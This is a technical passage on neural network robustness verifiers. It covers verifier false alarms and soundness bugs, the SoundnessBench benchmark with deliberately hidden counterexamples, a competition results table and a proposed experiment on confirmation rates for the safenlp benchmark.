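The three best verifiers solved nearly the same number of problems but failed on different ones. NeuralSAT solved 27 of the problems with ε near the exact limit, while the others solved 19. It solved only 6 of the 14 problems in the first row, while PyRAT solved all of them. Running more than one verifier should therefore reduce false alarms, as it did for Maleki and Adibi.

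These miss rates were measured on problems designed to be difficult, and the verifiers ran on a 32-core processor, which probably put tools that rely on a GPU at a disadvantage. The rates are more useful for finding a verifier's weak points than for predicting how often it will fail on an ordinary network.

In some of the failures, with ε set to 99.9% of the exact limit, several verifiers reported violations that do not exist rather than answering "unknown", mainly because of numerical tolerances. In a separate test with ε above the limit, one popular verifier reported false properties as proved. Troxell and colleagues traced this to a bug in how it handled properties with several alternative violation conditions. The verifier's developers have since fixed the bug.

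### Hidden violations

SoundnessBench tests the opposite case, using properties known to be false. Zhou and colleagues planted 206 counterexamples in 26 networks and made them hard for attacks to find. They trained each network to misclassify one random altered version of each selected image, while using adversarial training to make it classify other altered images correctly.

The two aims conflict, and two changes made the training work. First, the loss stops favoring a larger lead for the wrong class once that lead reaches a small fixed amount, because a large lead would make the violation easier for attacks to find. Second, adversarial training reuses altered images from several recent rounds, because training only on new ones tended to undo earlier progress. Zhou and colleagues then discarded every case where a stronger attack found a violation or where the planted input had not become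 a violation.

On these properties, every failed certificate is correct, and any claimed proof reveals a bug. The benchmark exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

The 2026 competition included 60 problems of this type, some with planted violations and some without.

| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Penalised answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
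| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |

SuperSimple left 49 problems unsolved. At least 45 were missed violations and only three were known false alarms, the reverse of the pattern on the other benchmarks. Treating a failed PGD run as evidence of robustness would have been wrong on more than 90% of these problems. This is an extreme case, because ordinary networks are not trained to hide violations, but it shows that the 88% figure depends on how the networks were chosen and trained and doesn't hold for PGD in general.

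CORA also found no violations here, although it tests candidates derived from zonotopes. The planted violations were designed only to evade gradient attacks, so a search using bounds could plausibly have found some of them. One tool's result on 60 problems doesn't rule out that other bound-based methods would.

### Measuring the confirmation rate

None of the experiments described earlier measures the confirmation rate separately. Koller and colleagues' test on safenlp comes closest. Counting only the violations found in its first round would give the rate for zonotope candidates on that benchmark.

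A similar experiment for linear bounds would be easy to run. The safenlp benchmark is a good place to start, because the answers to all 1,080 problems are known and its networks have only 30 inputs and 128 hidden ReLUs. There are also only two classes, so each problem has a single margin. The steps would be as follows:

1. Compute a linear bound for every problem, with no splitting, and keep the problems whose certificate fails.
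2. Derive one closed-form candidate for each failure, run it through the network and count the confirmed violations.
3. Repeat this with other slope settings and with candidates from a linear program.
4. Test a random corner of the same box, and the corner that the gradient at the centre points to. These show how much the bound adds.
5. Start a short PGD run from each of these points, with the same number of steps, and count the violations again.

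The results should include the confirmation rate over all failed certificates and over only those whose property is false. With bounds as tight as SuperSimple's, 919 certificates would fail and 662 of those properties would be false, so even a perfect method could confirm only 72% of its candidates. Dividing the number of confirmed candidates by 662 instead would show how often the method finds a violation when one exists.

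The random corners matter because violations are common on safenlp and may fill a large part of some boxes. If so, almost any corner would be a counterexample, and we would learn little about the bounds from a high confirmation rate. Problems with a smaller ε, where violations are rarer, would be a harder test. Recording how far each bound fell below zero would also help show whether larger shortfalls lead to more confirmed violations, as some search methods assume.

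The confirmation rate can depend more on the choice of test problems than on the method. If the test set leaves out every image on which PGD succeeds, as the vision transformer benchmark does, few false properties remain and the rate will be close to zero for any method. The experiment should therefore use a random sample of correctly classified inputs and report for how many of them PGD alone finds a counterexample.
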